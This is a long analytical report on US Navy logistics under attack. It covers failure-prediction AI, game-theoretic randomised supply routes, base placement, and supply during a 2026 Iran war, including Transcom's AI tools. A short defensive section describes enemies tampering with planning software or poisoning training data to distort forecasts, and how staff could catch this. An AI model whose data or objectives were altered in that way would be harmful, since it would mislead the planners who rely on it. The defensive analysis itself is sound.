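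Both cases are about safety, and neither shows how many more days the aircraft were available. They also involve large fleets of similar machines, which give a model many examples to learn from. A class of ten oilers gives it far fewer, although the model could also learn from merchant ships with the same engines.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Most of the US Air Force's AI work on maintenance was still experiments or market research nearly four years after the audits, according to officials in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (August 2026). The service uses prediction software on the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. It is testing tools that identify which F-16 parts are most likely to ground the aircraft, and it plans to add AI to B-52 maintenance within a year. Old aircraft suit this method because they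 have decades of repair records, but the colonel in charge of bombers called turning those records into reliable advice "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

Marine aviation is also at an early stage. *Transforming Marine Aviation Sustainment* (Laird 2026) quotes its 2026 plan, which describes maintenance as work that "remains reactive". Unscheduled repairs make up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the work. The Marines are adding vibration sensors to the drive system of the MV-22 tiltrotor aircraft so that they can replace worn gearboxes when needed instead of after a fixed number of hours. Laird mentions readiness gains of 15–25 per cent from similar supply systems in commercial aviation but gives no source for them, and reports no results from Marine squadrons.

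Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-in-command, reported to Congress that the number of Navy aircraft grounded for lack of parts fell by 9 per cent between August 2025 and April 2026 (Kilby (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness*). He credits a live display of parts shortages, the tracking of individual parts by serial number and work on predictive models for air wings at sea. The Navy was still working to introduce the models, so better records may account for most of the fall.

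The destroyer *Curtis Wilbur* is an example of what a crew can do without AI. The ship, then 31 years old, left for a seven-month deployment in March 2025 with only two reported equipment failures. The surface force's commander, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, attributes this to regular meetings at which sailors told the ship's leaders what was holding up their repairs (McLane, in *Status of the Force*).

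The Pentagon's newest tool, Monument, is meant to show where repair money would do the most good. It estimates how much buying more of a particular part would raise readiness, according to Luckenbaugh (2026) in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*. This is the same search for the binding constraint, applied to spare parts instead of oilers. It could be more useful than another failure alert, since a forecast is wasted if the replacement part is out of stock.

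### The Navy's 80 per cent goal

In 2024 Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy, set a goal of having 80 per cent of the fleet "combat surge ready" by 2027, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A ship, submarine or aircraft meets this standard if it has the crew, training and equipment to deploy at short notice.

The standard grew out of an information problem. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commanders urgently asked for six destroyers. The Navy sent them, but Kilby later said that it would have struggled to name the next six (Taylor (2026), in *VCNO Kilby acknowledges gap in combat surge readiness*). Better software could quickly identify the next ships to send, but it wouldn't make them ready.

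| Part of the fleet | Ready in April 2025 | Ready in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface ships | 68% | 62% |
| Submarines (attack submarines only in 2026) | 67% | 62% |
| Carriers and their aircraft | 70% | 76% |

Among surface ships, cruisers and destroyers were at 66 per cent in 2026, but the amphibious ships that carry Marines were at 47 per cent. *Surface Navy 2026* (Fabey, 2026) reports that Kilby called 80 per cent a "stretch goal" in January. Two of the three groups are moving away from that goal, so the Navy looks unlikely to reach it across the fleet by 2027.

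Failure prediction addresses only part of this standard. A destroyer whose pumps all work can still fall short if it lacks sailors, training or missiles. McLane counted 6,559 unfilled posts at sea across 157 warships in January 2026, or about 42 a ship.

### Shipyards, parts and manufacturers' data

The Navy has made its clearest progress at the shipyard. Surface ships spent 7,094 days in late repairs in the 2019 budget year and 3,266 in 2025, and Kilby expects 2,344 in 2026. The drop between 2019 and 2025 is equivalent to having more than ten extra ships available for a full year. McLane says repairs are more punctual because of changes in process and staffing, and now wants to add AI-written production schedules. Even so, the Navy expects to finish only 62 per cent of repairs on time in 2026. Surface readiness also fell while delays were shrinking, so late repairs can't be the only problem.

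The repairs also take a long time. Ships spent up to a year in dry dock on average in early 2025, and the Navy wanted to cut this to between 100 and 150 days, according to South (2025), in *Navy's readiness push means longer maintenance for current ships*. That would save at least seven months each time. Long deployments in 2026 will add to the work. The acting Navy secretary told Congress that every extra 30 days at sea means about 6 per cent more maintenance, according to Breaking Defense. Seck (2026), in *Readiness bill coming due for Navy after marathon carrier deployment*, reports that Kilby expects the effects still to come.

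The main limit on attack submarine readiness is shipyard capacity. Kilby says that reducing the number of submarines under repair to ten would by itself bring the force to 80 per cent. Failure prediction could help indirectly by showing the yard what work to expect, although an alert about a worn valve doesn't free a dock. Before the amphibious ship *America* went in for repair, the Navy inspected 69 of its tanks to determine what the job would involve. Good forecasts could do the same for machinery, so that the yard orders parts early and finds fewer surprises.

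The yards would still need workers to make the repairs. The Navy's four public shipyards lost more workers and hired fewer than planned in 2025, leaving them short of engineers and skilled tradespeople (Caudle, *On the Posture of the United States Navy*, 2026). The Navy is studying whether to build another public yard. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for keeping equipment ready, said in May 2026 that there was "no short-term fix" for the shortage of repair workers, because a new welder can't replace one with 40 years' experience (Luckenbaugh).

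The shortage of civilian mariners still kept 15 supply and other support ships tied up in May 2026, when Military Sealift Command had 6,146 mariners and needed 8,805. Predicting an engine failure on one of those ships does not increase the support the fleet receives.

Caudle, who now heads the Navy, told Congress that the 80 per cent goal depends directly on the stock of spare parts, for which a 2025 law provided $2.1 billion. Crews that can't get a part often take it from another vessel, which turns one repair job into two. On Virginia-class attack submarines, this happened more than 1,500 times in 2021 and fewer than 800 times in 2025, which is still about two a day.

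Sometimes the Navy can't make a part or order it from another firm because the manufacturer owns the drawings. *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* (Gebhardt, 2026) describes an F/A-18 generator component that the Navy could neither repair nor buy from another firm because the contractor would not share the technical data. In another case, the only maker of an antenna was running 13 months late. Even if the Navy had predicted either failure perfectly, the aircraft would still have had to wait for the same supplier.

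Gebhardt finds that the US government has access to the data for fewer than half the parts on most of the platforms studied, and that platforms for which it has less data tend to have lower availability. Gebhardt works for Govini, which sells software for this purpose. The link may not be causal, because advanced aircraft are hard to maintain and also contain more proprietary parts. Access to the data seems to widen the choice of suppliers for both ships and aircraft, but it didn't make substitute parts for ships easier to find, probably because many of their components are specialised. So a navy that gains access to the drawings may still have to wait while a second factory learns to make the part.

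## Planning supply routes that an enemy can attack

The supply schedule that burns the least fuel is usually also the easiest for an enemy to predict, because the enemy can estimate most of its inputs, such as which ports are open, how fast an oiler sails and roughly where the fleet is. In the earlier example with two supply ships and three warships, only two of the 12 possible plans kept every warship at or above half its fuel. An enemy who did the same calculation would have only those two plans to prepare for, and would probably expect the one that burns less fuel. The enemy could also estimate the timing, since a destroyer needs an oiler about every eight days.

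Military planners call an attack that stops supplies in transit an interdiction. A planner who expects one has to give up some efficiency to be less predictable. Planners can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, to work out how much being less predictable helps.

### One ship and two routes

Suppose a navy has one supply ship and two routes to its fleet. The ship can deliver 10 units of supplies by route A or 6 by route B, which is longer. The enemy can block one route, and the ship delivers nothing if it takes that route.

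| | Enemy blocks A | Enemy blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Navy uses A | 0 | 10 |
| Navy uses B | 6 | 0 |

If the navy always uses A, the enemy learns this and blocks A, so the fleet gets nothing. Always using B fails in the same way. The navy can instead choose at random, using A with probability p. Its average delivery is then:

6 × (1 − p) if the enemy blocks A

10 × p if the enemy blocks B

The enemy will choose whichever option gives the navy the smaller average, so the navy does best by making the two averages equal. At p = 3/8, the average is 3.75 whatever the enemy does. The navy uses its better route less than half the time because the enemy has most reason to block it. Tossing a coin would guarantee an average of only 3, so using the right odds raises the guaranteed average by 25%.

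Even so, the enemy prevents more than 60 per cent of what route A would deliver in peacetime. When both sides choose their best odds, the enemy catches the ship on 47 per cent of trips. If the ship sinks when caught, it will make about one delivery on average before it is lost. A second ship would help more than any choice of odds, because the navy could use both routes at once and would always deliver at least 6.

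### From two routes to a real map

*Contested Logistics: A Game-Theoretic Approach* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024), written with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, extends this kind of game to several vehicles and several types of cargo. The defender chooses routes for trucks, trains and aircraft. At the same time, an attacker with a limited budget chooses which links of the network to cut. The defender then sees the cuts and can change what each vehicle carries, but not where it goes. A vehicle that reaches a cut link is destroyed with its cargo, although it can unload at a warehouse before that point. Only complete sets of supplies count toward the score, so a rifle delivered without boots and a helmet adds nothing.

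There are far too many possible plans to list, so the paper's method, called double oracle, starts with a few for each side and finds the best odds of using each one. An optimiser then finds each side's best new plan against the other side's current odds and adds both plans to the game. These steps repeat until neither side can gain more than a tiny amount from a new plan. In the two-route game, the method might start with the navy using A and the enemy blocking A. The navy's best reply is to use B, and the enemy's best reply to that is to block B. Once all four choices are included, the navy's odds of using A settle at 3/8.

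The researchers tested the method on small random grids and two maps. One map shows southern England in the Second World War, with provinces taken from a video game. The other covers the area around Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, and has 17 stations, one train, one truck and one aircraft. On the Mariupol map, the best plan without an attacker scores 1.60, but two well-chosen cuts reduce that to zero. The best random mix of plans scores 1.04 against two cuts, which is 65 per cent of the score without an attacker.

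The rule of thumb of simply spreading the vehicles over different routes reached at most 69 per cent of the best mix's score on the Mariupol map and less than half on the English one. Some predictable journeys were still safe enough. One English train took nearly the same route every time, but the attacker left it alone in about two cases out of five because it made a long trip for a single load.

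The paper also tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker. These are the scores on the Mariupol map:

| Cuts the defender prepared for | No cuts | 1 cut | 2 cuts | 3 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A defender who prepares for three cuts and faces none loses about 18 per cent of the score, while one who prepares for none and faces two or more loses all of it. Expecting one cut when two come lowers the score by 25 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for expecting two when one comes. Caution reduced the score more on the English map, where preparing for an attacker who never came lowered it by about a quarter.

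The method's main limit is the size of the problems it can handle. The problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows how to solve every large case quickly. The random grids had two trucks and at most 49 points, and to save time the researchers usually stopped each search for the defender's best reply after five seconds. The US Navy's ordinary scheduling model, which includes no attacker, handled about 900 points and 25 supply ships. The game also lasts only one round, so a vehicle can't turn back when its driver hears about a cut.

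A simpler version can handle much larger maps. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) plan one journey at a time on road networks with up to 56,410 points, which takes seconds to a few minutes. On one Californian map, a vehicle that always takes the fastest route has a 3 per cent chance of surviving the strongest attacker in the test. Varying the route raises this to 70 per cent. On a second map, where the roads pass through a few bottlenecks, varying the route raises the chance from under 2 per cent to only 29 per cent.

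The sea has both kinds of geography. A ship can cross open ocean by countless routes, but it must leave from one of a few ports, perhaps pass through a strait, and finish at the fleet. An attacker can wait at those places and ignore the ocean between them. Neither paper includes a sea map, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to oilers. *Contested logistics: Resilience of strategic highways and railways* (2025) describes progress on quantitative models in this field as limited. A naval project by Dougherty and colleagues (2020) at the Naval Postgraduate School favoured well-defended convoys for bulk supplies and small, widely scattered vessels for shorter routes where the threat was greater.

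### Where to put supplies before a war

Storing supplies near the fleet shortens the route an enemy can attack, but the enemy can also attack the bases that hold them, as Iran did in 2026. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, using 20 assets, including aircraft, fuel depots and munitions, and five bases in the Pacific and Indian Oceans with room for five assets each. A planner who fills the most valuable bases first leaves Diego Garcia empty.

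The paper scores each placement with this formula:

efficiency = readiness × share of bases in use ÷ log(cost + 2)

Value-first placement scored 0.222, 20 per cent below random placement's 0.278. The paper calls this a 25.1 per cent penalty, but that figure is how far random placement scored above value-first placement. Readiness and cost were the same in both cases. The whole gap arises because random placement used five bases and value-first placement used four, giving coverage scores of 1.0 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. The penalty therefore reflects the researchers' decision to reward coverage, and a planner who sees no use for an outpost on Diego Garcia would have no reason to accept it.

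A second experiment is more informative because it includes the likely threats. A program that accounted for them beat value-first placement by 10 to 20 per cent when the enemy favoured the most valuable bases. The lead was 3 to 10 per cent when, in most scenarios, the enemy concentrated its attack on one randomly chosen base. It disappeared when every base faced the same level of threat, because both methods then chose the same bases.

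The third experiment added an enemy who watches where the assets go and changes targets. A version of the program that anticipates this did best when intelligence was badly misleading, with a forecast that gave a 95 per cent chance of no attack and a 5 per cent chance of a devastating strike on the most valuable base. Against an enemy who could see every placement, this version scored 158 per cent higher than the ordinary one in that case, but roughly 60 per cent lower under two other threat assumptions. In one of these, it kept moving assets back towards the threatened base. The paper describes these losses as small, but in points both are slightly larger than the biggest gain.

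The paper's statistical tests show that chance variation within the simulation did not produce the main results, but they can't show that a real enemy would behave like the simulated one. Planners can trust conclusions that follow from the logic of the problem, such as the weakness of a fixed plan against an enemy who knows it. The percentages depend on invented threats, so they are a poor basis for deciding how many tankers to buy. An exercise at sea would be a better test. One staff could plan deliveries with the software and another without it, while a third team used real satellite images to look for the ships.

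### Sand's three approaches

Erik Sand, who teaches at the US Naval War College, approaches the problem through budgets and organisation. His *Fighting to Supply the Fight* (2024) sets out three ways to supply a fleet under attack.

"More Is More" means sending extra supplies to every place that might need them and accepting that some will sink or go to waste. The United States did this in the Second World War. It is the only one of the three approaches that can fix an overall shortage, but Sand doubts that Congress would pay for it in peacetime. It also takes time, as the build-up of 1940 to 1943 did.

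"Efficient to Be Effective" means using live information to send scarce supplies wherever they matter most. This requires accurate reports, quick decisions and fast transport, all hard to get in a war. Sand expects only limited help from better information technology, because much of the delay comes from commanders who compete for the same supplies and pass their disputes to the top.

"Forecast and Push" means predicting what each unit will need and sending it before anyone asks. Losing communications disrupts it less because it does not depend on live data. But if the forecast is wrong, planners may not find out until the supplies have gone to the wrong place, when the mistake is hard to correct. The last great-power war at sea ended in 1945, so forecasters have to rely largely on exercises, war games and artificial data.

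Sand would combine the three approaches but give priority to forecasting and pushing under present budgets. Food and fuel suit the first approach because they are cheap and widely available. Medical supplies and spare parts suit the second, and munitions suit the third.

That order of priorities is reasonable for a navy that cannot buy many more ships, but sending supplies before they are requested takes more cargo space. Suppose three of four groups of warships will each need 100 tons a week and the other will need 140, but nobody knows in advance which one. A planner who waits for requests ships 440 tons. A planner who doesn't wait has to send 140 tons to every group to be safe, or 560 in total, which is 27 per cent more. A forecast that correctly rules out two of the groups cuts this to 480 tons, saving 80 tons of cargo capacity.

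### Reed's case for random deliveries

Most military supply is a "pull" system, in which units use something, order more and wait for it to arrive. According to DVIDS, this works well in peacetime but becomes a liability when supply lines are disrupted. *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, a paper published by the University of Arkansas, points out that a request also reveals a unit's intentions and exposes its communications to an enemy. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, wants the US military to be able to switch between pull and push as conditions change.

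*AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a September 2026 speech by General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command. Reed called the habit of precise, regular delivery a "self-induced vulnerability" because enemies can now use AI to find the patterns in it. He wants to replace it with "randomized push logistics", which would use AI to vary routes and predict demand. He offered no measurements of how much this would help.

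A planner can choose a route at random by rolling a die. Software is useful for calculating how likely each route should be, as in Černý's games, and for checking that every possible route still gets the fuel there in time.

Random routes also take up ship time. In the earlier example with a base 2,200 miles away, suppose the oilers take a 700-mile detour on half of their passages. The average round trip grows from 20.2 days to 22.2, and the number of oilers in the cycle rises from 2.02 to 2.22. This cancels out the benefit of cutting two days of waiting. A navy can use the two days it saves through better planning to deliver more fuel or to become harder to predict, but not both.

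Pushing supplies forward early has a political cost as well, because a rival may take it for preparation to strike first.

### How AI could help an enemy find the ships

Random routes protect supply ships only if the enemy has to guess where the ships are. An oiler is large enough for satellites with cameras or radar to record. Image-recognition software could then pick out the ships in each picture, compare them with known types and link the sightings into tracks. Reed's warning about enemy AI is general, and there is little public evidence on how well such systems find naval supply ships, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

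A ship at 15 knots can travel 90 nautical miles in six hours. If an analyst takes that long to find it in a satellite image, it could be anywhere in an area of about 25,000 square nautical miles. If software finds it within an hour, the area is only about 700. Because the area shrinks with the square of the delay, even a modest gain in speed helps the searcher a great deal. The attacker still needs a satellite in the right place and a weapon within reach.

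The software would also raise false alarms, for the same reason that failure-prediction software does. Suppose one of 500 ships in the region is the oiler. A program that recognises the oiler 95 per cent of the time and mistakes 2 per cent of other ships for it will raise about ten false alarms for every true one. If the enemy can predict the oiler's route well enough to rule out all but 50 ships, the program will raise only about one false alarm for every true one. A regular schedule makes the enemy's image software more useful because it makes the route easier to predict.

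An enemy could use a language model to predict supply movements from port notices, tanker charters and sailors' online posts. For example, a charter for a large tanker, followed by a fuel delivery to a quiet port, could suggest where oilers will load next.

In the two-route game, an attacker who finds the ship in time on 40 per cent of trips cuts the average delivery from 3.75 to 2.25. The navy cannot recover that loss by changing how often it uses each route, so it has to make its ships harder to find, for example by sailing among merchant ships or using decoys. Dougherty and colleagues found that supply vessels survived better if they reflected less radar and made less noise.

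A planner might notice that the enemy has worked out the schedule when hostile drones or submarines keep appearing at meeting places. The number of interceptions is a weaker clue, because in the two-route game an enemy who is only guessing can catch the ship on as many as five trips in eight. Ten interceptions in ten trips would happen by luck only about once in a hundred times, so they would point to a leak, but no navy would accept losing ten ships to find out. It is better to have a separate team predict next week's deliveries from public information and to change the schedule if the team guesses too well.

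### False data and manipulated software

According to Lawrence, Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". An enemy who gets into a supply database could do more harm by changing a few numbers than by deleting everything, because the staff would notice an empty database at once.

Planners can catch many false numbers by comparing records. When an oiler transfers 5,000 barrels, its own stock should fall by that amount and the warship's should rise by the same, so an intruder has to change both records to hide a false number. Planners can also check fuel records against a ship's movements. At the US Navy's peacetime rate of 646 barrels a day, a destroyer should burn about 3,200 barrels in five days. If the database shows that it burned 1,000, someone should ask the crew to measure the tanks.

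A careful intruder would make smaller changes. If an intruder added 20 barrels a day to a destroyer's fuel record, each day's change would attract no attention, but after a month the ship would have 600 barrels less than its record shows, or nearly a day's fuel. Honest mistakes usually go in both directions, so a long run of small errors in the same direction is the warning sign.

An enemy might also alter the planning program. If someone secretly lowered the penalty for a fuel shortage, the program would leave warships half-empty, but its schedules would still look normal. Staff can detect this by running a few small problems whose answers they already know, such as the one with two supply ships and three warships, and checking that the program still finds the best plan.

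That test would miss false training data that distorts the forecast for just one port. Planners can look for such distortions by comparing the forecasts with the old planning tables and investigating any large difference. They can also check a language model's summary against the original messages. If a port closure appears in the summary but in none of the messages, the planner should call the port before redirecting any ships.

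### Jammed links and software that works offline

A planner can lose contact with a ship because the enemy jams or damages its radio. Sand notes that a navy may also limit its own transmissions so the enemy cannot detect its ships. In each case the planner first notices a missed report. If the ship had not announced a period of radio silence, it may be in trouble.

A planner can easily overlook a missed report if the screen still shows the last known figure as though it were current. Suppose a destroyer last reported five days ago, with full tanks. It has since burned about 3,200 barrels if it stayed on patrol, or 6,000 if it was hurrying to a battle, so 42 to 69 per cent of its fuel is left. If the software displays this range and the age of the report, the planner can see that the ship may already be below its safety level.

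Ships also need planning software that works without a connection to shore. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer designed their route planner for low-power devices, including handhelds, although they tested it on a server processor. Without a connection, the software can use only what the crew already knows, so it may plan a route through a strait that closed the day before.

Random plans make radio silence harder, because an oiler and a warship have to choose the same meeting place without talking. Staff ashore can make the random choices in advance and give both crews the list. An enemy who captures the list would know every meeting on it, so each list should cover only a few days. If the enemy is waiting at an unlikely place that appears only on the list, the staff should assume the list has leaked and switch to another.

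Two supply ships that plan separately while out of contact may both promise to serve the same warship, leaving another with nothing. If every plan has a number and a time, then when the crews reconnect they can see that they were working from different versions. Until then, they need a simple rule that everyone learned before sailing, such as going to a second meeting place if nobody arrives within 12 hours.

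## What the 2026 Iran war showed about software and supply ships

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back the same day at the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Manama, Bahrain. Within days, Iranian missiles and drones had destroyed much of the base, and the US Navy had lost a supply hub it had used for decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy carrier’s problems are tied to attacks on U.S. base*. Meanwhile, staff at US Transportation Command (Transcom) used AI tools to track the disruption. The war is the closest thing yet to a real test of what such tools add when a distant fleet loses its base.

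### From Bahrain to Diego Garcia

For 25 years, American ships in the Middle East could load close to where they worked. *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Robert Hein, director of maritime operations at Military Sealift Command, comparing that position to "the parking lot of a giant gas station". Iran's attacks put those ports at risk, including Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates, one of the harbours where US carriers usually stopped. The Navy also used ports in Oman but had to stop for some time because of drone and missile strikes, according to Bill Hamblet, a retired captain at the U.S. Naval Institute, quoted in *Keeping Epic Fury alive* (Mishra, 2026).

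The Navy turned to Diego Garcia, about 2,200 miles from the carriers in the Gulf of Oman. Britain controls the island and at first refused to let the United States use it against Iran. On 1 March, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed its use for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The island soon became the Navy's main shipment point, an unnamed US official told the New York Times, whose report the Inquirer carried. If Britain had kept refusing, no plan that used the island would have worked, however good the software.

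The longer distance made resupply harder. In the earlier worked example, a base this far away needs twice as many oilers in the cycle as one 300 miles away. The distance also made it harder to rest the crew. During the Vietnam War, a carrier off the Vietnamese coast could reach Subic Bay in the Philippines in two days. At 20 knots, a carrier in the Gulf of Oman would need more than four and a half days to reach Diego Garcia.

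Iran fired two medium-range ballistic missiles at Diego Garcia on 20 March. One fell short, and a US warship shot down the other. The Inquirer suggests that Iran targeted the island because it had become the supply hub, although its long runway would also make it a target. Either way, planners could no longer treat the island as safe.

General Randall Reed, the head of Transcom, said in April that his command never plans around "a single point of success". The command was using alternative ports and airfields and spreading its fuel across more storage sites, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, also moved forces to new bases to make them harder to hit.

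The Pentagon's inspector general found that Iranian strikes had damaged hundreds of US military and diplomatic buildings in the region (Peck (2026), *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*). Equipment losses reached as much as $3.7 billion and included nearly 60 aircraft, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told sailors that the service would not return to its Bahrain base "anytime soon" (Ceder and Simkins (2026), *Navy not returning to damaged Bahrain base ‘anytime soon,’ top officer says*). Reserves might have covered an absence of a few weeks, but the Navy had to build a lasting replacement.

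### The tanker rotation

The replacement was a rotation of consolidation tankers that Hein calls a "tanker treadmill". Before the war, oilers usually loaded in port, but now the tankers sail out to them. Rear Admiral Chris Stone, Transcom's director of plans and logistics, described keeping one tanker at the front while another fills up (Altman and Trevithick, *Iranian Attacks Change Way Navy Refuels Its Ships In Middle East*, 2026).

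Hein said there were "no more logistics hubs" for the ships to visit, but the tankers still had to load somewhere. Reed said Central Command was receiving fuel from Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

A rough calculation suggests the rotation could work. At the peacetime rates used earlier, two carrier strike groups burn about 10,200 barrels a day, so a tanker carrying 300,000 barrels could supply them for 29 days. A second tanker sailing at 15 knots could make the round trip to Diego Garcia in a little over 14 days, including two days of loading, and would be back about two weeks before it was needed. If the groups burned twice as much, each tanker's load would last just under 15 days, and two tankers would barely be enough.

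In the peacetime case, software that saved a day of loading would give the fleet no more fuel, since the second tanker already has time to spare. If the fleet used fuel twice as fast, a day's delay could leave the oilers without a tanker to load from, and careful scheduling would matter much more. The Navy has not published how many tankers it used or how long they waited, so the actual margin is unknown.

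Wartime consumption is also uncertain. Hamblet says a carrier takes on about a million gallons of jet fuel every three days in peacetime, and every day or day and a half when its aircraft are flying more. Even at the peacetime rate, the *Ford* would have taken on about 109 million gallons during its 326-day deployment, but the Navy counted 14 million transferred. Fuel loaded in harbour is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Hamblet may have been thinking of the size of one delivery or of a short, busy period.

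In April, the Navy was fitting tankers with extra equipment so that they could also refuel destroyers directly. Hein said that a tanker needs about six hours to refuel a destroyer, while an oiler needs about two. A destroyer that refuels every eight days would therefore spend 15 more hours a month refuelling if it used tankers, or about 2 per cent of its time. A navy short of oilers would probably accept that. The greater concern is safety, because the destroyer has to hold a steady course for six hours beside a large, clumsy ship full of fuel.

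The Navy had 15 of these tankers worldwide in April. Stone said that when a crisis begins, they are the first thing regional commanders ask Transcom for, and that the command could not meet current needs without accepting risk elsewhere. If he could pay for only one thing, he would choose more tankers. Stone works for the command that built the AI tools, so his choice suggests he considers tankers the scarcer resource. But he was speaking at a naval trade show, where officials often argue for ships.

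The tankers also reduce what Stone called "predictable, vulnerable port visits", the same weakness that led Reed to argue for randomised deliveries in September, as Lawrence reports. Hein wants to extend the rotation to food, which would be harder because food is moved on pallets rather than pumped through a hose.

### What the long deployments cost

The supply system kept the carriers in the region, but staying there strained their crews and machinery. By November, the Navy had sent five of its 11 carriers there, according to *USS George Washington leaves the Middle East as replacement carrier arrives* (Slayton, 2026). The table shows when each carrier took part and how the deployment affected it.

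| Carrier | Part in the war | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| *Gerald R. Ford* | Came from the Caribbean, returned home in May | 326-day deployment, in maintenance since July |
| *Abraham Lincoln* | From the start until its relief in August | Nearly nine months at sea without a liberty port |
| *George H.W. Bush* | Left Virginia on 31 March, still there in December | More than eight months away, with a brief port stop in Thailand |
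| *George Washington* | August to mid-November | Three months away from the western Pacific |
| *Theodore Roosevelt* | From mid-November | Extra maintenance before it left |

A liberty port is a harbour where sailors can leave the ship for a few days. Navy rules also let a captain request a "beer day" for a crew that has been at sea for 45 days. The *Lincoln*'s crew had been at sea long enough to qualify for five. Fifth Fleet did not say whether any ship had requested one.

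The *Ford*'s deployment was the longest by a US carrier since the Vietnam War. The Navy's rate is 6 per cent more maintenance for every extra 30 days at sea, so the *Ford* needed nearly 30 per cent more work than after a six-month deployment. Hamblet adds that flight crews worked 10 to 15 days before taking a day for maintenance, instead of the usual five or six.

Oliverio (2026) argues in *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* that wartime decisions and the availability of carriers worsened a strain that began before the war. Ellis-Jones (2026) reports in *Where Are The American Aircraft Carriers?* that the Navy drew on lessons from the long deployments when it gave the *Roosevelt* an extra, unannounced maintenance period before it left. That may make the *Roosevelt* more reliable, but shorter deployments would require more carriers ready to take over.

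The reported shortages are harder to judge. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a lack of basic supplies on the *Lincoln* and the worsening mental health of its crew. President Trump dismissed concerns about the ship and said carrier deployments were "not nearly long enough". According to Mishra, Navy officials had already denied reports that sailors on the *Lincoln* and several other ships were not getting full meals.

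That denial dates from the spring, while Blumenthal wrote when the *Lincoln* had been away for nearly nine months. A ship can have enough food in April and run low on some items by August, or have plenty of food but no fresh fruit, soap or replacement uniforms. The ship's weekly stock records would show whether the complaints were right, but the Navy has not released them. The Inquirer's report links the problems to the loss of Bahrain. That inference is reasonable, but a crew this long at sea might have complained of shortages even with a hub nearby.

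### Where the war and the blockade stand

By late April, the two sides had a fragile ceasefire, and the US Navy was enforcing its first blockade of Iranian ports. The United States resumed the blockade in mid-July (Hilotin, *US blockade of Iran*). It was still in full effect on 3 December, with the *Roosevelt* and the *Bush* in the Arabian Sea (Ellis-Jones, 2026, *USS George Washington Heading Home After Combat Deployment To The Middle East*).

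Since July, American forces have turned back 163 ships, or a little more than one a day, and disabled six that ignored orders. The latest of the six was a cargo ship that an aircraft hit in the stern on 26 November. Three days later, US forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's crude oil exports have fallen almost to zero, and the US military estimates the lost revenue at more than $33 billion, according to International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026). Iran is still attacking ships in the strait but has not broken the blockade.

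Neither side seems close to ending the conflict. Iran promised in November to use "all available means" against the blockade, and Trump said on 1 December that the United States was not looking for an agreement. Hegseth has said the Navy can hold the blockade "indefinitely", but the *Bush* will need relief soon, and its crew's families were told to expect a deployment of up to 12 months.

The supply problem has changed since the bombing campaign. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts the war's cost by the end of June at $33.4 billion, not counting repairs to bases. Munitions made up two-thirds of that, or $22.3 billion. A blockade that stops about one ship a day uses few munitions, but it needs fuel, food and rested crews for as long as it lasts. Unless heavy fighting resumes, the Navy's ability to keep up the blockade therefore depends more on tankers and relief ships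 than on bombs.

### What AI did at Transcom

When the war began, Transcom already had its main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It started using Maven in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). Maven brings satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and intelligence reports into one display. It also links each record to the real object it describes, such as a port or an aircraft, so different programs can use the same data.

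When the war started, Transcom moved its data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its global operations centre, next to the officers directing aircraft and cargo. They normally worked in another building and received requests by email. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes the result, based on an interview with Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer.

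When an officer brought the specialists a problem, they had 24 hours to build a simple working tool, which they then improved as the officers used it. The team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Some are still in use, though Samuelson did not say how many.

One of them filtered diplomatic messages for Transcom's political adviser, who was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables. Some contained limits on the use of bases or on flights through a country's airspace. The tool summarised the cables that affected transport and answered questions about them. This is the clearest way that AI could have helped deliveries. If a government closes its airspace, staff who read the cable an hour later can reroute an aircraft before it takes off, but by the next morning the aircraft may already have turned back. The tool could also do harm if it missed a restriction.

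Another tool prepared Reed's morning briefing, summarizing a day of aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said the same work used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours". If this means five hours of work in total, the tool saves about 35 staff hours a week, less than one full-time job. If it means five people working for several hours each, the tool saves the work of a few full-time staff.

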